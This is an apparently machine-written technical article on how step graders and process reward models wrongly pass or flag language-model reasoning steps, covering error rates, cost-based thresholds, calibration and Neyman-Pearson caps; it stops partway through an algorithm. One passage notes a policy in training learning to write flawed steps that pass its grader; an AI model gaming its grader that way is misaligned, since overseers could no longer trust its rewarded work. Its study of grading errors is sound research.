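# False Acceptances and False Rejections When Grading the Reasoning Steps of Language Models

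## How reasoning steps are graded, and the two ways a grade can be wrong

When solving a mathematics problem, a language model usually writes out its working before answering, and a step grader judges that working one step at a time. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. It makes a false acceptance when it passes a flawed step and a false rejection when it flags a sound one. A stricter grader makes fewer false acceptances but usually more false rejections, so how strict it should be depends on how the grades will be used.

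The usual alternative to a step grader is an outcome checker, which checks only the final answer or runs the finished code. Outcome checks are easy to run, but they miss bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the earliest error in 3,400 machine-written solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set.

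### Steps, and what can be wrong with them

Take a short problem. Pens cost 3 dollars each, and an order of five or more gets 2 dollars off. Two friends buy six pens and split the bill equally. How much does each pay? Suppose a model writes:

1. Six pens at 3 dollars each cost 6 × 3 = 18 dollars.
2. Six is an even number.
3. The order gets the discount, so the bill is 18 − 2 = 14 dollars.
4. Each friend pays 14 ÷ 2 = 7 dollars.

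The right answer is 8 dollars. Step 3 is clearly wrong because it contains a subtraction error, but Steps 2 and 4 are harder to classify.

Step 4 correctly divides a wrong total from an earlier step, and annotation schemes differ on how to label such steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake and labelled that step and everything after it incorrect, so step 4 would count as incorrect. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), annotators judge each step independently, ignoring earlier errors, so step 4 would count as correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) asks whether a step is valid given the steps before it, and step 4 arguably is. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest error.

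Step 2 is true but does not help solve the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) has a "neutral" label for such steps in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant. However, judgements of usefulness are unreliable. *PRO-Step* (2026), which grades models that answer questions by searching for documents, compared its automatic labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, where the grader had to decide whether the text added new useful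 information. Those reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the low figure is based on few cases.

Even plain flaws are of several kinds. Zheng and colleagues list wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. How much justification a step needs is partly a matter of taste.

Solutions have no natural division into steps. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues first split solutions at double line breaks, but this left some in fragments and others in long paragraphs, so they had a language model insert new breaks. The choice of where to split affects the statistics. If a solution contains one flaw, 10% of its steps are flawed when it is split into ten steps, but 20% are when the same text is split into five.

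### Who does the grading

Human graders are slow, and they disagree. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and reference solutions to consult. Three of them labeled each solution, with a fourth and fifth added if needed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. A published error rate for a step grader is therefore always a rate of disagreement with labels that may themselves be wrong.

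Process reward models (PRMs) do most automated grading. They are trained to score each step given the problem and the steps before it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs. A discriminative PRM reads the problem x and the solution up to step t and outputs a number, rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)), where f is the trained network and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 1 for sound steps and towards 0 for flawed ones. A generative PRM writes a critique of the step, then gives a verdict. Its score is often the probability it assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

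A general language model can also grade steps without special training. With the ProcessBench prompt, which *Step-KTO* (2025) reproduces, the model receives a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs. It is instructed to return the index of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if it finds none.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names three common sources of labels for training PRMs: human annotation, automated judges and sampled continuations. With continuations, a program has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often the final answer is correct. This measures the chance of eventual success rather than the validity of the step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some PRMs estimate that chance, while others estimate whether the step is correct. A strong model might correct the error in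 step 3 of the pen problem and still reach the right answer, so continuations would give a flawed step a good label.

### The two errors and their rates

Suppose a PRM gives steps 1, 2 and 3 of the pen problem scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70, and any score above 0.5 passes. All three steps pass, so the flawed step 3 is a false acceptance. With a threshold of 0.8, the grader correctly flags step 3, but it also flags step 2, which is true but useless. If such steps count as sound, flagging step 2 is a false rejection. In that case, no threshold grades both steps correctly, because step 3 has a higher score than step 2.

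Lightman and colleagues give a similar example from a real solution. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags match again. The PRM accepted a step that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

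Each graded step is either flawed or sound, and the grader either passes or flags it, so there are four possible outcomes. The flawed share f is the proportion of all graded steps that are flawed. The false-acceptance rate α is the share of flawed steps that the grader passes, and the false-rejection rate β is the share of sound steps that it flags.

| | Grader passes the step | Grader flags the step |
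|---|---|---|
| **Step is flawed** | False acceptance: αf of all steps | Correct flag: (1 − α)f |
| **Step is sound** | Correct pass: (1 − β)(1 − f) | False rejection: β(1 − f) |

The same table works for whole solutions or final answers, but the rates do not carry over from one level to another.

Both α and β describe the grader alone. A user of the grades often wants to know something else, namely how far to trust a pass. That is precision, the share of passed steps that are sound:

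precision = (1 − β)(1 − f) / [(1 − β)(1 − f) + αf]

Precision depends on the proportion of flawed steps as well as on the grader. If α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and 20% of steps are flawed, 1,000 steps yield 720 correct passes and 60 false acceptances, a precision of 92%. If half the steps are flawed, the same grader's precision falls to 75%.

Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, combines both error rates into one number. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that ignores the text and passes a random 70% of steps has α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, so J = 0. A negative J means the grades are worse than chance. The index weighs both errors equally and doesn't show which one a grader makes more often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports two PRMs that both have J of about 0.26. One passes 69% of flawed steps and rejects 5% of sound ones, while the other passes 26%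 of flawed steps and rejects 48% of sound ones.

A grader that outputs scores has a different pair (α, β) at every threshold. The curve through these pairs is its ROC curve, which by convention has α on the horizontal axis and 1 − β on the vertical. Chance performance lies on the diagonal, and J is a point's height above it. Changing the threshold moves the grader along its curve, so reducing both errors at once requires a better grader. Lightman and colleagues chose a threshold when they used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones. The large PRM slightly favoured positive labels, so they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM put more than 20% probability on a negative label. A prompted model that returns only a verdict has a single point instead of a curve.

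The literature mostly calls these errors false positives and false negatives, but sources use the terms differently. In most work on reward models, "positive" means "correct", so a false positive is a flawed step that passed. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* uses "error" as the positive class, so a false positive there is a sound step that the grader flagged. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" both for solutions that an outcome checker accepts because they reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, and for flawed solutions that the PRM accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. From here on, false acceptance means passing something flawed or wrong, and false rejection means flagging something sound or correct, whatever words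 a source uses.

### Why steps and solutions have different base rates

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Part of the gap arises because one flawed step is enough to spoil a solution. If each step in a ten-step solution has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only about 35% of solutions will have every step correct.

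The rest comes from how Lightman and colleagues collected the data. In a small first phase, labelers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a good one. Only 58.6% of those steps were correct, but 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly. For the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the researchers picked solutions that had a wrong final answer and a high score from their current PRM. In that phase, 74.1% of steps and 13.2% of solutions were correct. Labelers also stopped at the first negative step, so a wrong solution contributed only one negative label, even if later steps were also wrong. The 14.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model solved problems.

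The remaining 26.9% of steps include neutral ones as well as flawed ones. *Athena* (2025) reports that 76% of PRM800K steps are good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, so f is 12% if neutral steps count as good and 24% if they count as bad. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, and this choice changed their final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The share of flawed steps also varies with the problems. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, it is 26.0% in the training data, 36.4% in a test set drawn from questions the model often gets wrong, and 22.1% in another test set. Precision measured on one set of problems may therefore not hold on another, even if α and β stay the same. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance can also affect the grader, because ordinary training on mostly correct steps teaches PRMs to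 accept too many steps.

### What the grades are for

Grades are mainly used to rank sampled solutions so that a system can return the best one, to provide rewards for training, and to locate the first error so that a person or program can repair it. For someone looking for the first error, a false rejection early in the solution flags a correct step, while a false acceptance of the real mistake leads them to look for it in later steps.

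Training needs more explanation. The model in training is the policy, and many of the experiments on grading errors train it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath*. For each problem the policy writes a group of G solutions, and a grader gives each a reward rᵢ. The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and that of solutions with a negative advantage less likely. If two solutions out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. In this basic form every word of a solution shares one advantage, even if some of its steps are sound and others flawed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a step-level version, which normalises the PRM's step scores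 across the whole group and gives each word the sum of the scores from the steps that end at or after it.

Because GRPO only compares solutions within a group, a group whose rewards are all equal teaches nothing. Every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, add that training may not stand still on such a group, since GRPO usually includes a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a reference model, and that pull remains. If each of G independent samples earns a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, the chance of a group without a learning signal is

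q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight samples, the chance that a group carries no signal is under 1% at q = 0.5 and 66% at q = 0.05. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rates at which one 8-billion-parameter model reached the correct final answer. At G = 8, 44% of the groups would carry no signal, and at G = 64, 17% still would. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full.

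Here q is the probability that a solution is rewarded, which can differ from the probability that it is correct. If a share p of the policy's solutions is correct, and the grader accepts a share α of wrong solutions and rejects a share β of correct ones, then q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. On a problem the policy never solves, a perfect grader rewards nothing, so the group gives no learning signal. With α = 0.1 and eight samples, at least one wrong solution is rewarded 57% of the time, and the policy then learns from reward differences caused entirely by grading errors. False rejections can remove a useful signal, because the policy learns nothing from the only correct solution in a group if the grader rejects it.

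## Choosing a threshold when the costs of the two errors are known

When a grader outputs scores, the user must decide which scores pass. The usual threshold for PRMs is 0.5, according to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025). That choice makes sense if both errors cost the same and the scores are accurate probabilities. For other cases, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard rule, which is to assign a cost to each error and make the decision with the lower expected cost.

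### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the probability that a step is flawed, given everything the grader can see. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the step is a mistake only if the step is flawed, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_FA. Flagging it is a mistake only if the step is sound, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FR. Passing is cheaper when

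p × C_FA < (1 − p) × C_FR

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives p × (C_FA + C_FR) < C_FR. The grader should therefore pass a step only if

p < C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

If the two errors cost the same, the grader should flag a step when p, the probability that the step is wrong, is above 1/2. If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection, the threshold drops to 1/10, so the grader should flag even a step that is 85% likely to be sound. Elkan compares this to refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Many process reward models (PRMs) output the probability that a step is sound, so a threshold of 1/10 on p means passing only steps that score above 0.9.

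Correct decisions can have costs too. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that the rule still works if C_FA is the extra cost of passing a flawed step instead of flagging it, and C_FR is the extra cost of flagging a sound step instead of passing it. Suppose the policy rewrites every flagged step at a cost of 1, and a flawed step that passes costs 5. Flagging a flawed step also costs 1, so C_FA is 4, C_FR is 1, and the threshold is 1/5. Using 5 for C_FA would wrongly give 1/6. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake and advises measuring every cost from the same baseline.

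### A worked example

Suppose a grader sorts 10,000 steps into three groups by their probability of being flawed. The grader is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the steps it gives a 24% chance of being flawed, 24% are flawed.

| Probability of being flawed | Steps | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| 24% | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |
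| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| All steps | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

These scores allow four distinct choices of threshold. The last two columns give the total cost, first when each error costs 1, and then when a false acceptance costs 9 and a false rejection costs 1.

| Groups flagged | False acceptances | False rejections | α | β | Cost at 1 to 1 | Cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
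| 60% only | 400 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.044 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 24% and 60% | 160 | 1,160 | 0.16 | 0.129 | 1,320 | 2,600 |
| All | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50% and the grader flags only the 60% group. If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection, the threshold falls to 10% and the grader also flags the 24% group. This adds 760 false rejections and removes 240 false acceptances. Flagging the 24% group is worthwhile even though most of its steps are sound, because the total cost is 2,600 instead of the 4,000 it would be with the 50% threshold.

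A user can decide which groups to flag without knowing the exact cost ratio. Flagging the 24% and 60% groups minimizes the expected cost for any ratio between about 3.2 and 49, because the threshold then lies between 24% and 2%. It is therefore enough to know that a false acceptance is between four and forty times as costly as a false rejection.

### Where the flawed share enters

The flawed share f does not appear in Elkan's threshold because it is already part of p. To separate the two, let ℓ be the likelihood ratio of a step: how common such steps are among flawed steps, divided by how common they are among sound ones. By Bayes' rule,

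p / (1 − p) = ℓ × f / (1 − f)

The left-hand side is the odds that the step is flawed. Substituting this into the threshold rule gives an equivalent one, which is to pass the step only if

ℓ < (C_FR / C_FA) × (1 − f) / f

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) write the equal-cost rule in this form in *Neyman-Pearson classification*. In the example f is 10%, so the cutoff for ℓ is 9 when the two errors cost the same and 1 when a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection. The three groups have likelihood ratios of about 0.18, 2.8 and 13.5, so the decisions are the same as before. Doubling the cost of a false acceptance lowers the cutoff exactly as much as doubling the odds that a random step is flawed.

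The same trade-off has a simple picture on the ROC curve. The average cost per step is

C_FA × f × α + C_FR × (1 − f) × β

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that all points with the same average cost lie on a straight line. The slope of that line is

(C_FA × f) / (C_FR × (1 − f))

Lines further up and to the left represent lower costs, so the best threshold is at the point where a line of this slope, lowered from the top left corner, first touches the curve. In the example, the slope is 0.11 when the costs are equal, and the line touches the curve at α = 0.40 and 1 − β = 0.956. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the slope is 1, and the line touches at α = 0.16 and 1 − β = 0.871.

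Youden's index J is highest where a line of slope 1 touches the curve, so choosing the threshold with the best J amounts to assuming that C_FA × f equals C_FR × (1 − f). If 10% of steps are flawed, this treats a false acceptance as 9 times as costly as a false rejection. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, describe a common default for unknown costs that has the same effect, which is to make an error on the rarer class more costly in proportion to its rarity. This is convenient, but the harm an error does need not depend on how rare its class is.

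The slope can also determine which of two graders to use. Agrawal and colleagues reported two PRMs with nearly the same J, a lenient one (α = 0.69, β = 0.05) and a strict one (α = 0.26, β = 0.48). If 20% of steps are flawed, the two PRMs cost the same when a false acceptance costs about 4 times as much as a false rejection, and above that ratio the strict PRM costs less. At 9 to 1, however, neither is worth using, because flagging every step would cost less. Counting each false rejection as 1, the cost on 1,000 steps would be 800 for flagging everything, about 850 for the strict PRM and about 1,280 for the lenient one.

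### When scores are not true probabilities

A grader can rank steps well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose the grader in the example is too lenient and divides the true odds of a flaw by five. It then reports about 0.4%, 6% and 23% for the three groups. The ROC curve stays the same because the order has not changed. But at a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the 10% threshold catches only the last group, and the cost goes back up from 2,600 to 4,000. Any threshold between 0.4% and 6% is best for this grader's scores.

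One remedy is to ignore the formula and search for the threshold on labelled data, which Ling and Sheng call empirical thresholding. This method requires only an accurate ranking. Lightman and colleagues made a similar correction when they used a 20% threshold to offset their large PRM's bias towards positive labels. If the grader were calibrated, this threshold would imply that a false acceptance costs four times as much as a false rejection.

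In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how far PRM scores are from true probabilities. They treated each score as the chance that the policy would reach a correct final answer, then sampled continuations from each partial solution to see how often it did. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups the scores by value and averages the gap between the mean score and the observed success rate in each group. For one widely used PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the error ranged from 0.10 to 0.51 depending on the policy and the problems. Most errors were overestimates, which were especially large on competition problems from AIME. Fine-tuning on sampled continuations reduced the worst figure to 0.07.

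Ranking solutions does not require calibration, as Park and colleagues note, but other decisions do. They tested a rule that uses the PRM's score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a 99% chance of at least one correct solution takes about log(0.01) / log(1 − s) samples. The original PRM overestimated s so much that the rule drew only about one sample per problem. A small Llama model then solved 23% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, compared with 48% when it always drew 64 samples and the PRM picked the best. With calibrated scores, the model solved 46% and drew 64% as many samples as it did when always drawing 64.

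To find flawed steps, Elkan's rule requires the probability that a step is flawed, which is different from the chance of success after that step, even if that chance is perfectly calibrated. If a policy solves a hard problem only one time in ten, a sound first step may have a success score of about 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag it.

A calibrated grader can also lose its calibration when the mix of steps changes. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If the flawed share changes from f to f′, then

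new odds = old odds × [f′ / (1 − f′)] / [f / (1 − f)]

Suppose the grader from the example moves to harder problems where half the steps are flawed. The odds of a flaw rise ninefold, so the true probabilities in the three groups become 16%, 74% and 93%, but the grader's scores stay at 2%, 24% and 60% unless it is adjusted. If the two errors cost the same, the best threshold on those outdated scores drops from 50% to 10%, and the cost per 10,000 steps is 1,444, compared with 2,222 under the old threshold. If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a false rejection, the best threshold drops from 10% to 1.2%. Every step is then flagged, at a cost of 5,000 per 10,000 steps, compared with 7,844 under the old threshold.

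The formula assumes that only the proportions of flawed and sound steps have changed, and that the steps within each group still resemble the earlier ones. Harder problems may well lead to different kinds of mistakes. In that case the ROC curve changes, and the right threshold can only be found with new labelled data.

### Building the costs into training

Costs can also enter before or during training, as Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, explain in a survey of methods. Resampling changes the training data by duplicating examples of one class or deleting examples of the other. Weighting leaves the data alone but makes errors on one class count for more in the loss. With a weight w on flawed steps, the usual cross-entropy loss for one step is

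−[w × y × log(p̂) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p̂)]

where y is 1 for a flawed step and 0 for a sound one, and p̂ is the predicted probability of a flaw. For steps whose true probability of a flaw is p, the prediction that minimises the average loss is

p̂ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

A weight of w multiplies the true odds of a flaw by w. A weight of 9 would move the example's scores from 2%, 24% and 60% to 16%, 74% and 93%, as if half the steps were flawed. A threshold of 50% then flags the groups that originally scored 24% and 60%, as a threshold of 10% did on the original scores.

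Resampling the training data can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of sound examples by p* / (1 − p*) makes a 50% threshold act like a threshold of p*. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, that factor is 1/9, which would cut the 9,000 sound steps to 1,000. But deleting examples wastes data, and duplicating them can cause overfitting. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative called rejection sampling, which considers each example once and keeps it with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it.

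Either way, the scores are no longer probabilities. A step with a 24% chance of being flawed now gets a score of 74%. A user who trains with a weight of 9 and also lowers the threshold to 10% counts the costs twice. In the example, that user would flag every step, at a cost of 9,000.

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* describes a classifier trained to detect flawed reasoning steps. Only 26% of the training steps were flawed, so the researchers gave those steps a weight of 3 to stop the classifier from simply predicting the majority class. If the classifier fits the weighted loss well, though, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 25% that the step is flawed. Using 50% as the threshold would then treat a false acceptance as three times as costly as a false rejection.

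Studies in other fields suggest that rebalancing often harms calibration without improving ranking. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, after resampling the classes to equal size. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

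Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found smaller effects for some methods. In tests of tree-based models on five datasets, the average calibration error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 when examples were duplicated and 0.186 when examples were deleted. Deletion raised the error partly because it left too little data. SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, raised the error to 0.061, and recalibrating on held-out data then lowered it to 0.021. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage, and notes that moving the threshold has the same effect on the two errors without changing the probabilities.

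Importance weights may have little lasting effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights changed a network's predictions early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes in its training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) likewise found no difference between weighted and unweighted training on an imbalanced set of images. The effect might last in a PRM that never fits its noisy step labels perfectly.

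Weighting can even make a network worse at the task the weights were chosen for. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with missed cases counting 99 times as much as false alarms. Training without weights and then adjusting the predictions gave a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run. They found the same advantage on a standard image classification task. They argue that heavy weights reduce the benefit of learning fine distinctions. With a weight of 99, the best predictions for cases with true probabilities of 30% and 60% are 97.7% and 99.3%, so telling them apart lowers the loss very little.

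Elkan himself advised training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. Work by Parra at the City College of New York supports this for large samples, but only when the model can represent the true probabilities. None of these comparisons involved a PRM, and the 99 to 1 weights are extreme. Still, moving the threshold is easy and reversible, so it makes sense to try it first.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that PRMs accept too many flawed steps because most of their training steps are correct. Some of those false acceptances may result from using a threshold of 0.5, which suits equal costs. A lower false acceptance rate α after rebalancing the training data does not necessarily mean that the grader has improved, since a different threshold might have lowered α by as much. The grader has improved if its false rejection rate β is lower than before at the same α.

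### Why a step error has no fixed cost

Elkan's rule takes the costs as given, but Li and colleagues report that experts can supply them in only a few applications, and that most users set them arbitrarily or tune them to improve some measure of accuracy. The costs can vary between cases, as long as they are known when each decision is made. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank can calculate a separate threshold for each transaction. A step grader rarely has a comparable figure for the cost of an error.

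The consequences of misgrading a step depend first on how the grade is used. For example, a grader might pass step 3 of the pen problem despite its subtraction error. If a person is looking for the first error, this wastes some of that person's time. If a system is choosing an answer to return, it may return a wrong answer, or the misgrading may have no effect because another solution gets a higher score. If the grade is a training reward, passing step 3 can make the policy more likely to repeat the mistake.

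The cost of an error also depends on the other grades. Once a grader has flagged one step and the system has discarded the solution, an error on a later step makes no difference. Flagging a sound step is harmless if several other correct solutions pass, but it can lose the answer if the step belongs to the only correct solution. The expected cost of errors on 1,000 steps is therefore not the sum of 1,000 separate costs, although the worked example assumed it was.

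Agrawal and colleagues argue that false rejections mainly slow down a search, while false acceptances steer it towards flawed reasoning. If so, C_FA should be larger than C_FR, but the argument does not establish by how much. The argument also does not hold everywhere, since a false rejection in GRPO can remove a group's only useful signal.

What the policy does next matters as well. Passing step 3 does little harm if the policy is strong enough to correct the error later, but a weaker one may build the rest of the solution on it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this effect from ordinary grading error for PRMs that estimate the chance of success. If r is the PRM's score, q₁ the chance of success for the policy that supplied its training data, and q₂ the chance for the policy that now uses it,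 then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracketed term is the PRM's own error, and the second is the difference between the two policies. In the paper's experiments on problems with images, scores were too high when the policy being graded was weaker than the one that generated the training data. A change of policy can therefore make the scores wrong even if the grader and the problems stay the same.

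Training on the grades makes the threshold harder to choose because the policy changes as it learns. As the policy improves, the share of flawed steps may fall, which calls for a more lenient threshold. But if it learns to write flawed steps that pass, α rises even though the grader has not changed. Elkan's correction for a new share of flawed steps then no longer applies, because the flawed steps are different. Capping one error rate avoids having to specify the costs, but for the same reason, a threshold that meets the cap on the old policy's steps may not meet it on the new policy's.

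## Capping one error rate when the costs are not known

A user who cannot put a cost on each error may still know how much of one error is acceptable, for example that at most 5% of flawed steps should pass. Neyman-Pearson classification starts from such a cap. Tong, Feng and Zhao (2016), in *A survey on Neyman-Pearson classification and suggestions for future research*, consider the method useful when people cannot agree on costs or find it morally unacceptable to assign them, as may happen in diagnosing a serious disease.

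### The problem and its solution

Let a be the highest acceptable false-acceptance rate. The task is then to

minimise β subject to α ≤ a

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the equivalent problem for hypothesis tests in 1933. By their lemma, the best rule under the cap passes a step only if its likelihood ratio ℓ is below a cutoff. The cost rule has the same form, but here the cap sets the cutoff.

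Passing a group of steps that contains a share u of all flawed steps and a share v of all sound ones raises α by u and lowers β by v. The ratio ℓ = u/v is therefore the increase in α per unit decrease in β. The best rule under the cap passes the groups with the lowest ℓ first and stops when α reaches the cap. Any other rule that meets the cap must pass some steps with a higher ℓ in place of steps with a lower one, so it passes fewer sound steps for the same α.

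In the 10,000-step example, suppose α is capped at 0.20. Passing the group with a 2% chance of being flawed brings α to 0.16, and also passing the 24% group would bring it to 0.40. The grader should therefore flag the 24% group, which leaves β at 0.129. It could do slightly better by passing a random sixth of that group, which would bring α to 0.20 and lower β to 0.115. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) gives the full lemma, which includes this randomisation for ties. Randomising rarely matters for a PRM, because few steps get exactly the same score.

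A PRM does not output ℓ, but a threshold on its score gives the same decisions if the score ranks steps in the same order as ℓ does. If the ranking is worse, the cap can still hold, but β will be higher than necessary.

The solution does not depend on the flawed share f, so *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* treats the class proportions as unknown. An example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares capping one error rate with minimizing total errors. Suppose flawed steps have normally distributed scores with mean 0, sound steps have normally distributed scores with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds are equally common, the threshold with the fewest total errors is 1, which passes 16% of flawed steps. If sound steps become twice as common as flawed ones,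 that threshold drops to 0.65 and passes 25.7% of flawed steps. A 5% cap keeps the threshold at about 1.65 in both cases but flags 36% of sound steps.

Capping one error rate can greatly increase the other. Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers on gene data from 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a cancer, of whom 56 were at high risk. Three standard classifiers labelled between 31% and 60% of the high-risk patients as low-risk. A Neyman-Pearson classifier with a 5% cap on this error reduced it to 3.8% but labelled 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk.

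### Which error to cap

Statisticians call the capped error "type I" and the other "type II". A cap on α limits the share of flawed steps that are accepted, so a false acceptance is the type I error. This cap suits a user who will build on the accepted steps, such as someone checking a proof.

The method works equally well with β capped and α minimised. That makes sense when a flag has serious consequences, such as sending a step to a human expert or ending the solution. Small error rates also add up over a long solution. If a grader flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a ten-step solution with no flaws has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once.

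A user can also try to cap both rates, but the grader may not be accurate enough to meet both caps. If the highest Youden's index J on its ROC curve is 0.26, then α + β is at least 0.74 at every threshold, so no threshold can keep both rates under 30%.

### Why tuning to the cap is not enough

Choosing the most lenient threshold that passes no more than 5% of a sample of labelled flawed steps does not reliably keep the true error rate within a 5% cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets drawn from the two normal distributions above. Each data set had 1,000 items, about half of them from the protected class. The true error rate exceeded 5% in about half of the data sets, and choosing the threshold by cross-validation was no better.

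The false acceptance rate observed on a sample is only an estimate of the true rate. With 500 flawed steps and a true rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard error of about one percentage point and is about as likely to be too low as too high. If the threshold is set so that the observed rate is 5%, the true rate therefore has close to an even chance of being above 5%. More data makes the excess smaller but hardly changes how often the true rate is above 5%.

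Tuning the costs until the observed rate meets the cap has the same weakness. In simulations by Li and colleagues, again with a 5% cap, classifiers tuned this way exceeded the cap in 30% to 66.5% of runs, depending on the classifier type.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's solution is to leave a safety margin and calculate exactly how large it must be. The user chooses the cap a and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds the cap. For a step grader, their "umbrella algorithm" works as follows:

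1. Set aside n flawed steps that played no part in training the grader.
2. Score them for soundness and sort the scores from lowest to highest, T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ … ≤ Tₙ.
3. For each k from 1 to n, calculate v(k), the sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) (1 − a)^j a^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and pass a new step only if its score is above Tₖ.

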